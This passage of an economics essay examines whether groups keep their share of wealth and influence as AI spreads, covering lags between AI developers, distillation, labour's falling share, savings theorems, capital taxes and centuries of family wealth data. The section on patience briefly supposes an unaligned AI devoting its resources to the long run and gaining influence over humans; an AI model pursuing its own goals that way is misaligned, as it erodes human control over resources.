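Other causes of delay may not shrink in this way. Even if the machines became very cheap, a poor country might still lack reliable electricity, affordable loans or engineers. Personal computers and the internet reached slow-adopting countries about six years later than fast-adopting ones, and mobile phones about eight years later. Countries also differ in how much they use a technology once they have it. Across 25 major technologies, average use in non-Western countries was 47% of the Western level.

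In Latham-Proença's central scenario, AI raises annual growth in the leading economies from 2% to 18% over 15 years, and poorer countries get the same boost ten years later. The delay leaves poorer countries with about a fifth of the income they would otherwise have had, since e^(0.16 × 10) is about 5. The industrial revolution had a similar effect. According to Coefficient Giving, income per person was about five times as high in Britain as in Mali in 1800, and is about 25 times as high today.

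### How far behind followers are now

Several organisations estimate how long other AI developers take to match the leaders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute had compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

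| Followers | Skills | Measured by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | About 3 |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 on average |
| Open-weight models, most of 2025 | Hacking | AI Security Institute | 6 to 10 |
| Open-weight models, mid-2026 | Hacking | AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Hacking | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
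| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five areas | CAISI | About 8 |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its report, V4 Pro seemed to be only about two months behind. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a public set of competition mathematics problems, but V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the larger figures are probably closer to the truth.

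The gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the US, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. One independent ranking placed only two newer American models ahead of Kimi K3. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models.

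A lead of even a few months can mean a large difference in AI ability. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a developer four months behind has AI that can complete tasks 46% as long as the leader's can. At eight months behind, the figure is 21%. The same delay still makes far less difference to economic output. With output doubling every 25 years, a country eight months behind an otherwise identical one would have 49.5% of their joint output.

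### Copying a model without its computers

Developers can shorten the lag through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. This is close to literal strategy-stealing, because their model learns to imitate the stronger model without anyone having to understand how the stronger model works.

The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that US security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American AI has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

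The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than the American models. A model trained on another model's answers may do well on familiar kinds of questions without gaining all the skills behind them. Distillation could therefore narrow the gap on common tests faster than on new and difficult work.

A company that copies a model still needs computers to run it. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and US export controls limit the chips China can buy. If two developers had identical AI but one had 7% as much computing power as the other, the smaller developer would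 supply about 6.5% of their combined AI labour.

Two data centres aren't enough to compare two countries' total capacity. Efficient software also makes up for part of the shortage. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than an American model of similar ability on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared their costs. Still, a country could copy every American model within months and remain far behind in the amount of work its AI does.

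### Secrecy and withheld models

Comparisons of public models leave out the systems that developers keep for themselves. If a company uses a new model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release, the company had a seven-month lead, but a comparison of public models would show only four months.

This hidden part of the lag may be growing. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Rivals can't distil these models without access to them. But Amodei said that Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which gives rivals more time to catch up.

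METR, which had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. If the best internal models speed up research the most, the leading developers will accelerate before the others do. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

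When progress accelerates, the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months shrinks. The AI Security Institute's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, or from 8 to 5.5 at the midpoints. If progress also became twice as fast, as METR estimates, the leaders now achieve as much in 5.5 months as they used to in 11, so the gap in ability is more than a third larger than when the lag was 8 months. The comparison is rough because METR's estimate covers one company and isn't specific to hacking.

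### Whether followers can keep up

So far, followers have stayed within a year of the leaders despite export controls and secrecy. But their main ways of copying depend on what the leaders sell, publish or allow their employees to know. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and researchers who change employers can bring only what they understand. If companies kept their best models private and AI systems did most of the research, both routes would become less useful.

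Sales are harder to stop, because AI companies need money and compete for customers. Kokotajlo thought investors or a government might support a leading project for about five years even if it earned little revenue. Competitors would also take the customers that a company relying on such support turned away.

Researchers could test these views by measuring the lag in doublings instead of months. They would need to know when each company first used a model internally, and to test models on problems no developer had seen. If followers stayed the same number of doublings behind as progress accelerated, that would support Davidson's view that AI speeds up copying as much as invention, while a rising number would support Kokotajlo's prediction.

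We would learn more about influence by measuring the same thing for physical production. When a company builds a much better robot, economists could record how long other countries take to make an equally good one, and how many times the leading country's stock of robots doubles in the meantime. If two countries started out otherwise equal, the one behind would have 20% of their combined stock if it were two doublings behind, and less than 1% if it were seven behind.

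## How wages, ownership and saving set each group's share

Copying a rival's investments helps only people who have something to invest. Most people live mainly on their wages, so strategy-stealing gives them little protection if AI removes the economic value of human work.

The ability to work is a kind of asset, although its owner can't sell it outright. Suppose a 30-year-old has $20,000 in savings and expects to earn $50,000 a year for the next 35 years. At an interest rate of 5%, those wages are worth about $820,000 today. If AI made the person's work worthless tomorrow, they would lose about 98% of the combined value of their savings and future wages, and even a perfect investment adviser could protect only the $20,000.

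A whole group can lose share in the same way. Suppose 60% of the world's income goes to labour and 40% to owners of capital, and a group earns half of all wages but owns only 5% of the capital. Its share of income is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32%

If all income went to owners, the group would receive 5%. Its capital would still grow as fast as anyone else's, so no rival would have outcompeted it.

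### What people earn and own

*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, puts labour's share of income at about 60%, which is surprisingly high after two centuries of automation. Worldwide, wages come to about $60 trillion a year, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI and work.

Labour's share of income may have begun to fall. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) notes that capital's share has recently reached 44% in US businesses outside farming, though it is lower and steadier across the whole economy.

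Wealth is far more unequal than earnings. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. The table shows who owned the publicly traded stocks held by US households in 2023.

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

The US is more unequal than other rich countries, but Piketty found that wealth was more concentrated than income in every time and place with records.

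The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the value of homes much less than the value of companies. A typical US house costs $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of that price therefore pays for the building or for being near other people, neither of which helps to make robots.

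Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel think it could reach about 0.95, because stocks are likely to gain more than houses. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

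### Whether machines will still need workers

Owners have reinvested their profits for centuries without absorbing all income, because machines have needed workers. Extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so as capital piles up, each new machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers, but probably right about a future in which machines can run without them.

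Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out the simplest version. If machines can do everything workers do,

output = A K + B L

where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are how much each produces. Labour's share is B L / (A K + B L), which tends towards zero as people build more machines. Suppose workers produce 60 units and machines 40, and the machines' output grows by 10% a year. Labour's share falls from 60% to 18% after 20 years and to about 1% after 50, even though nobody's wage has fallen.

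Wages might rise if people and robots are good at somewhat different things, because a vast number of robots would make the remaining human skills more valuable. But wages could fall if robots became so productive that owners bought them instead of equipment for people to use. Trammell and Korinek therefore treat the effect on wages as uncertain, though they expect labour's share of income to shrink in nearly every model with full automation.

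The main reason this conclusion might be wrong is that people may keep wanting things that only humans can supply. If AI made everything else cheap, people might spend more of their income on those things, and labour's share could grow. Korinek has suggested childcare, sport, the arts and religious services as candidates, but Carlsmith expected AI to compete even with priests and poets.

Governments could also try to steer inventors towards tools that assist workers. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this could work forever, because rising wages are a reason to automate. If machines that do all human work can be built at some price, wages that keep growing will eventually exceed that price.

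### What work gives people besides pay

Workers can also strike, start companies and refuse orders. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) argued that people would lose this leverage along with their wages, while money would buy more than it does now.

Even rich investors struggle to buy talent today, because they often can't tell who has it and the most talented people often care too much about their own projects to work on someone else's. But a capable AI system will work on whatever its owner chooses, and anyone who can afford the computers can run thousands of copies. Investors might then fund hundreds of AI-run start-ups without human founders. L Rudolf L concluded that whoever held significant capital when AI replaced labour would have a permanent advantage, and that society might stop changing.

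One reader objected that large companies with ten times the talent and a hundred times the money often lose to newcomers. Google, for example, invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but fell behind OpenAI. Such cases are weaker evidence about a world where AI does the work, because newcomers have usually won through talented people whom richer rivals couldn't hire.

Votes are another source of influence, and people don't have to earn them. But L Rudolf L notes that only about 13% of people live in liberal democracies and, like Kulveit and colleagues, fears that states would stop listening to people they no longer needed. In a later comment on the essay, L Rudolf L said that readers had focused on personal savings and inequality, but that the main point was states' weaker incentives to listen to people.

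Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about votes. As long as democracy lasts, they expect redistribution to become easier, since governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work. They also suggest that people who aren't needed for production could still have power if they could cause enough destruction. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that engineered diseases mainly threaten humans, so they would give people little leverage over a state that relied on machines. A state might even see a large, dangerous population as a reason to control people more tightly.

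### Whether owners would keep their share

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander describes a common argument that if everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth stops changing. This argument applies the strategy-stealing assumption to investors. Before that point, however, wealth might become much more unequal as shares in AI companies rise sharply.

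Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argued that even if humans began with all the capital and nobody broke the law, their share would shrink quickly. His main example, like Duvenaud's, is the landed aristocracy during the industrial revolution. New technology creates new kinds of capital, and owners of the old kinds may switch too late. They can't protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because much of the growth happens in young companies that outsiders can't invest in. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

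Owners also lose some value to the people or AI systems they deal with. Suppose an AI agent can earn $100 with a machine, but the machine's owner expects it to earn only $90 and charges $90 in rent. The agent keeps $10, which it can invest. To prevent this, owners would have to know exactly what every customer could afford, which is hardest when technology is changing fast.

Small losses of share compound over repeated rounds of growth. Suppose the economy doubles in each round, and existing owners capture 99% of the new wealth. The original owners' share then shrinks by 0.5% a round and takes about 138 rounds to halve. If existing owners capture only 50%, which Millidge thinks is probably more than they capture today, the original owners' share falls by a quarter each round and is below 6% after ten rounds.

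This argument holds only if the gains that owners fail to capture go to people who act independently of them. In a reply to Millidge's essay, one reader imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given percentage of the capital also had that percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. New industries would then have made the aristocrats richer. Aligned AI would put today's owners in that position, and it would also address Millidge's worry that managers know more than shareholders and can ignore them.

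Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion. Founders and early employees now receive part of each new fortune, which limits how long old fortunes dominate. If the founders are AI systems that investors own, this source of turnover disappears. The disagreement with Millidge therefore depends mostly on whether AI systems will hold property of their own. Millidge recommended preventing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially, but had no objection to agents that strictly follow human instructions. Even with such agents, people whose savings aren't invested in the new industries could still lose share to other people.

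### Whether patience is a one-time advantage

Shares also change if some owners save more than others. Christiano addressed this by counting only the resources devoted to the long run. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1% of all resources and devotes everything to the distant future, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99%. Humans then devote 9.9% of all resources to the long run and the AI devotes 1%, which gives the AI about 9% of long-run influence. Christiano expected this advantage to occur only once.

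Whether he was right depends on how people save. They could set aside a tenth of their wealth, reinvest everything it earns, and live on the returns from the rest. Or they could reinvest a tenth of all their returns each year. They would save the same amount in the first year either way, but at a 5% return the results would be very different after a century.

| After 102 years | Set aside a tenth of wealth | Reinvest a tenth of returns |
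|---|---|---|
| Human holdings | about 1,700 | about 165 |
| AI holdings | about 165 | about 165 |
| AI's share of all wealth | 9% | 50% |
| Human spending per year | 4.5 | 7.4 |

If people set wealth aside, the AI's advantage happens only once, as Christiano expected. If they reinvest a tenth of their returns, their wealth grows at 0.5% a year while the AI's grows at 5%. The AI catches up when

e^((0.05 − 0.005) t) = 99, so t ≈ 102 years

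With returns of 50% a year, which are conceivable if machines build machines, it would take about ten years.

The reserved fund works only if people keep their spending at 4.5 units a year while they become 17 times as rich. That might be easier than it sounds, because people's wants may level off. A reader of L Rudolf L's essay asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. If wants do level off, people will save a larger fraction of their income without trying, and the rich already save a larger fraction than the poor. But another reader said that extra wealth could buy the energy to live twice as long, which people may never stop wanting.

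An aligned AI could carry out a plan to save or to spend, but a user who copies a patient rival still has to give up spending now. Saving is therefore a mild form of value-sensitive strategy, because how willing a user is to wait depends on what they value.

### A theorem about who keeps wealth

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that in complete markets, only patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs determine which savers keep wealth in the long run. Complete markets are those in which traders can buy a payment tied to any future event.

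Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a simple version. The same set of events can happen in every period, with the same probabilities. Each trader i has a survival index:

log β_i − Σ_s p_s log(p_s / q_i,s)

Here β_i is how much trader i values the next period compared with this one, p_s is the true probability of event s, and q_i,s is the probability trader i assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

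The proof uses the fact that trade continues until no swap can benefit both sides. At that point,

λ_i × β_i^t × π_i × u_i′(c_i) is the same for every trader

where λ_i is a fixed weight, π_i is the probability trader i gave to everything that has happened so far, and u_i′(c_i) is the value to the trader of a little more consumption. If impatience or bad predictions make β_i^t × π_i shrink relative to another trader's, u_i′(c_i) must grow relative to the other's. Total consumption has an upper limit, so the other trader's value for extra consumption can't fall to zero. Trader i's must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if trader i's consumption falls towards zero.

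Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. Suppose a fair coin decides each period's event. One trader knows the coin is fair and has a discount factor (β) of 0.95, while another thinks heads has a 60% chance but has a β of 0.98. The second trader's mistake reduces their wealth relative to the first's by about 2% a period, but their greater patience raises it by about 3%, so they eventually hold nearly all the wealth.

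Equal indexes don't guarantee steady shares. If one trader thinks heads has a 60% chance, another thinks 40%, and they are equally patient, neither is driven out of the market. But in the simplest model, where they divide their investments according to their beliefs, each head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. If they started with equal wealth and 100 tosses produced 55 heads, the first trader would end up about 58 times as rich. If they held the same beliefs, the ratio would never change. Copying a rival's patience and beliefs therefore preserves shares in this market, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies.

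The theorem covers only traders who live forever, whose patience never changes, and who always want more of a single good but benefit less from each extra unit. It also needs the limit on total consumption. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if the economy grows too quickly, and many people expect AI to cause such growth. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a growing economy and found that attitudes to risk also affect who survives. Even a slight difference in preferences could let someone with badly mistaken beliefs dominate. When only beliefs differed, traders with mistaken beliefs lost out extremely slowly.

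The result can also fail in incomplete markets. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, an over-optimistic trader saves too much and ends up dominating the market. Real markets are incomplete, since workers can't easily buy insurance that pays out if AI makes human labour worthless.

Trammell and Patel add that if everyone saves the same fraction of income, how people take risks determines who ends up with the most wealth. Suppose investors can repeatedly make an even-money bet that they win 60% of the time. Staking all their wealth each time gives the highest average winnings, but only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten bets. The Kelly rule is to choose the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth, which here is a fifth of their wealth and yields about 2% a bet. People who roughly follow this rule will eventually own almost everything.

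Trammell and Patel therefore expect wealth to end up with people who start rich, save patiently, take the right amount of risk and require their heirs to save and invest the same way. In an automated world, a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back.

### Holding shares in place

Governments could use taxes to stop patient owners from gaining a larger share. In the earlier example, keeping the AI's share at about 1% would require a tax of roughly 90% on its returns. Trammell and Patel favour a global tax on capital that takes a larger fraction from larger fortunes. They accept that it would discourage saving and so slow growth, more than a similar tax does today, because growth would depend on how fast machines accumulate.

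A note for economists, added in January 2026, considers a flat tax on spending, with the revenue divided equally among everyone. In a simple automated economy, this tax doesn't discourage saving. But if large investments earn higher returns than small ones, wealth still becomes completely concentrated, and only a tax that falls more heavily on larger fortunes would prevent that.

They also suggest higher taxes on large inheritances, since people seem to care less about money for their heirs than for themselves. Another suggestion is to require the rich to spend at a minimum rate. US foundations already have to spend 5% of their assets a year, but such a rule would barely slow an owner whose assets earned 50% a year. Taxes on land and other natural resources could currently raise only about 5% of total income, because those resources produce only about that much.

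Public ownership is another option. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank proposals by how much control they give citizens:

| Proposal | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | How to spend a regular payment, plus their votes |
| Public wealth fund | Companies, indirectly, through a state that owns shares |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and any votes attached |
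| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they can personally turn off |

A basic income can keep people comfortable while their share of capital shrinks to nothing. A public fund's share can also shrink if the fund pays out too much. Suppose a fund owns 30% of all capital and distributes all its returns, while private owners' capital grows by 3% a year. After 50 years, the fund owns about 9%. To keep its share at 30%, the fund would have to reinvest enough to grow by 3% a year as well.

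Giving people capital directly raises the same problem, because they might sell it. The government could forbid them to sell it or borrow against it. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which such restrictions can make people better off when they hold different beliefs, some of which must be wrong.

All these remedies need someone to enforce them, which is hard because capital moves more easily than people. Faster growth makes the problem worse. Suppose two countries start with equal capital, and investors put all new money into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, it will take less than a year. A tax haven that grew fast enough could become too powerful for other countries to punish. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international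 agreements easier to monitor and enforce.

Owners also need an enforcer, for the reasons Mohseni gave. Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, imagines a war in which the state takes the factories of owners who have no army and no useful skills. L Rudolf L thought people should secure their position while states still need them. Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic view of states may be too fatalistic, because nearly every developed country already supports elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. However, those people live among workers and taxpayers who expect to grow old themselves.

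Economists could narrow these disagreements by tracking labour's share of income in industries where AI does most of the work, and checking whether the money people save on those industries' products goes to services that only humans provide. To test Christiano's claim, they could follow people whose investment income suddenly rises and see whether their spending rises in proportion. Records of who owns new companies would show whether ordinary savers are missing the growth. The most important evidence about Millidge's argument would be whether any country's laws let AI systems own property and keep what they earn.

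## What history shows about families, elites and ruling classes

Many of today's rich families descend from people who were already rich centuries ago, but a family can stay above average for centuries and still lose nearly all of its original lead. This ancestry therefore doesn't show that people who have wealth can usually keep it, and it supports the strategy-stealing assumption less than it seems to.

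The strategy-stealing assumption is about shares, but many studies of families mainly measure rank. A family's rank is its place in the order from richest to poorest, and its share is its fraction of all wealth. These are easy to confuse with each other and with political power, which is the family's influence over laws and government. Suppose a family is 100 times as rich as the average, and its descendants are 1.2 times as rich as the average. The descendants still rank above most people, but if they make up the same fraction of the population as before, the family's share has fallen by almost 99%.

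Economists summarise inheritance with a number called the intergenerational elasticity, b. If a family is L times as rich as the average, its children will typically be L^b times as rich, and after n generations

lead = L^(b^n)

If L is 100, the lead after five generations is about 1.2 when b is 0.5, and about 3 when b is 0.75. It stays at 100 only when b is 1. If every family used strategies as good as its rivals', we would expect b to be close to 1.

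### Florence, 1427 to 2011

In 1427 the Republic of Florence surveyed the property of about 10,000 households for tax. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, used surnames to link this survey to the city's tax records for 2011. Since they couldn't trace individual family trees across the six centuries, they estimated what people with each surname earned and owned in 1427, then checked whether this predicted what people with the same surname earned and owned in 2011. About 800 surnames appeared in both records, covering 52,000 taxpayers in 2011.

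The elasticity of people's earnings today with respect to their ancestors' earnings in 1427 was about 0.04. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5% more today than people whose ancestors were at the 10th. For property wealth, the difference is 12%. When Barone and Mocetti reassigned the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the results showed a link this strong.

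Any link after about 20 generations is surprising. If b were 0.5 in each generation, the elasticity after 20 would be about one millionth. A constant b would have to be about 0.85 to leave an elasticity of 0.04. Barone and Mocetti found that social mobility was much lower in fifteenth-century Florence than it is now, which may explain part of the result.

But very little of the original lead is left. With an elasticity of 0.04, families whose ancestors earned about 3.4 times as much as others would now earn only about 5% more. Florence therefore provides strong evidence both that a trace of rank can last for centuries and that most of the original gap disappears over that time.

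The surname links are imperfect, because someone could have moved to Florence in 1700 and happened to share a name with an old local family. Giving more weight to rare and typically Florentine surnames left the estimates the same or slightly higher. The records also leave out families that died out or moved away, though families whose surnames disappeared had roughly the same earnings and wealth in 1427 as those whose surnames remained.

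### Rare surnames in England

In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins followed 21,618 people with rare surnames, using official records of what they owned when they died. At most 40 people held each surname in 1881, so people who shared one were often related. Clark and Cummins sorted the surnames by the average wealth of holders who died between 1858 and 1887, then tracked the same surnames for four more generations. The table converts their results into multiples of typical wealth in England.

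| Years of death | Rich surnames | Prosperous surnames | Poor surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858–1887 | 187 | 21 | 0.5 |
| 1888–1917 | 27 | 12 | 0.7 |
| 1918–1952 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| 1953–1987 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| 1999–2011 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The three groups stayed in the same order, but the rich surnames' lead fell from 187-fold to less than fourfold. Some of the first drop may be due to luck, since Clark and Cummins chose the rich group partly by how much its members happened to own at the start. Luck can't explain as much of the later drops, which continued in every generation.

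Clark and Cummins emphasised how slow this decline was. The elasticity for the rich and prosperous surnames averaged about 0.74 per generation, but only 0.43 to 0.50 when they compared individual fathers with their own children. To explain the difference, they proposed that wealth at death reflects both an underlying social status, which families pass on, and luck, which they don't. Luck averages out across many people with the same surname, so the surname average reflects the underlying status.

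Their model predicts that the elasticity of measured status between people n generations apart is θ × b^n. Here b is the elasticity of underlying status from one generation to the next, and θ is the factor by which luck weakens the measured link, which is the same for any two relatives. With b = 0.72 and θ = 0.6, this formula fits the data much better than raising the father-child elasticity to the nth power.

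| Wealth of children compared with | Measured elasticity | Father-child figure compounded | Status-and-luck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Grandfathers | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Great-grandfathers | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Clark and Cummins saw no sign that the rich surnames moved towards the average faster when inheritance tax was higher. The top rate was 4.1% for people who died between 1858 and 1887, and it averaged 69% for those who died between 1960 and 1993. However, the top rate applied only to the largest estates, and some families may have avoided it by giving their money away before they died.

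### What surnames measure

Other researchers dispute how much we can learn about families from surnames. Torche and Corvalan, in *Estimating Intergenerational Mobility With Grouped Data*, argued that persistence among surname groups can't be compared with persistence among individuals. Suppose one region stays twice as rich as another, each has its own surnames, and nobody ever moves. The average wealth of the two sets of surnames would never converge, so a surname study would find perfect persistence even if the children of rich and poor parents within each region did equally well.

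A review by Del Pizzo, Nybom and Stuhler (2026), *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, explains why this happens. People with the same surname may share only a distant ancestor, so they resemble one another mainly in traits that last for many generations. If parents pass on a trait with a strength of 1/5, the link falls below 1% after three generations, but with a strength of 4/5 this takes about twenty generations. Surname averages therefore give extra weight to the most lasting traits. In US census data, the review found that these traits included race and where people lived.

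Surname studies also disagree with one another. Arnold Kling's *Gary Solon on Gregory Clark* quotes the economist Gary Solon, who pointed out that many of them find much less persistence than Clark did. In *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, Santavirta and Stuhler (2024) traced some of the variation to how researchers build their samples. If the parents and children in a study come from different families that share a surname, random differences between those families push the estimate of persistence towards zero.

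These criticisms matter less for the strategy-stealing assumption than they might seem to. If Clark and Cummins overstated how well individual families keep their wealth, the true elasticity is even further below 1. Since the assumption is about groups, a lasting gap between regions or races is relevant evidence, whatever its cause. Del Pizzo and colleagues also think surnames are especially useful for learning how quickly differences fade in the very long run.

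### How families recovered after losing their property

Some families have regained their position after losing most of what they owned. About half of all wealth in the US South before the Civil War consisted of enslaved people, whom 21% of white households claimed as property. Emancipation eliminated that wealth, and the government compensated almost none of the slaveholders. Between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38% for the median white Southern household and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

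*The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) compares white households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in enslaved people. It links about 200,000 household heads to the 1870 census and 350,000 sons to the 1900 census. The households that had relied more on slavery were poorer in 1870. But the published version (Ager et al., 2021) reports that these households' sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900, and that the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

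Most former slaveholders kept their land, but so did the families they were compared with. The researchers doubted that special business skills made the difference, because the two groups had been equally rich and the pattern was similar in cities. Marriage seemed more important. Sons of slaveholders tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less, and these connections helped them invest in new businesses or move into office work. Planters also lobbied for laws that held down labour costs by restricting freed people's movement.

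The 1900 census didn't record wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from each son's occupation and where he lived. Two farmers in the same county would get the same estimate even if one owned ten times as much land. The study is therefore stronger evidence that sons regained their social position than that they regained their fathers' fortunes.

The families also recovered only relative to other Southerners. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, rich Southerners lost at least half their wealth, and about a quarter of that loss remained among their sons in 1900.

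The Chinese revolutions were a harsher test, because they took away schooling as well as property. *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) studied rural families that the Communist government had classed as landlords or rich peasants, roughly the top tenth of the population. Before the revolution, these families owned six times as much land per household as other families. Redistribution cut the Gini coefficient for land within a typical county from 0.5 to below 0.1. During the Cultural Revolution, the government closed secondary schools and universities for long periods, and barred these families' children when classes resumed. The generation of these families that grew up in those years had no advantage in wealth or education.

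By 2010, the grandchildren of the old elite earned 16% more than other people and had 11% more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues found that these grandchildren scored better on reading tests than others with the same education, worked longer hours and were more likely to think that effort leads to success. These differences were much stronger among people who lived with their parents and disappeared among those whose parents had died early, which suggests that parents passed on skills and attitudes at home. The old elite also did better in counties with strong clans, which are networks of related families.

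This recovery was remarkable but far from complete. Alesina and colleagues estimated that a grandchild of the old elite had a 14.5% chance of being in the top tenth, compared with 10% by pure chance. That is slightly higher than the US figure of 14.1% and well above Taiwan's 10.1%. But a 16% lead in income is small for families that once had six times as much land. The families earned nearly as much as the new Communist elite, but that elite excluded most of them, so they did not regain political power.

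*People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) found a similar difference between families and places after the fall of China's Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century. Elite families kept their status under the next dynasty, while the regions that suffered the most destruction did badly for a long time. Families that had lived through more destruction turned towards careers in the civil service, which they could enter by passing examinations.

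In all three cases, families recovered using things nobody could confiscate. Some of these are easier for rivals to copy than others. Any parent can try to teach a child to read well, but only a few people can marry into the best-connected families, and a connection loses its value if everyone has it.

### Why large fortunes shrink

Fortunes also shrink without a revolution. McBride found in *Thomas Piketty's False Depiction of Wealth in America* that 327 of the 400 people on the 1987 *Forbes* list of the richest Americans had dropped off it after about a quarter of a century, leaving only 18%.

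Dropping off a rich list is a poor measure of losing wealth. Someone whose fortune doubles can drop off if the cutoff triples. When a billionaire dies and four children inherit equally, all four may fall below the cutoff even though the family still owns the whole fortune. Turnover on the list reflects changes in individuals' rank at the very top more than changes in a family's share of wealth.

Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, looked at the fortunes themselves and argued that those of the richest American families have tended to erode. They accept Piketty's starting point that investments earn more than the economy grows. But a family can't reinvest everything it earns. The share of national wealth belonging to a typical heir grows at roughly

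return − taxes − spending − gifts − dilution − growth of national wealth

where dilution is the effect of dividing the fortune among heirs. Suppose investments return 5% a year, taxes take 1% of the fortune, the family spends 2% and gives away 0.5%, and national wealth grows by 2%. The family's total share then shrinks by 0.5% a year and takes about 140 years to halve. If the number of heirs doubles every 30 years, dilution costs each heir another 2.3% a year, and an individual heir's share halves in about 25 years.

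Dividing a fortune among heirs leaves the family's total share unchanged. Each heir's share can also hold steady if rich people marry one another. When two heirs marry and have two children, for example, each child eventually receives as much as each parent did. Marriage within the elite, which helped the sons of slaveholders to recover, can therefore protect large fortunes from dilution. Spending, taxes and gifts to outsiders still reduce the family's total share, no matter whom the heirs marry.

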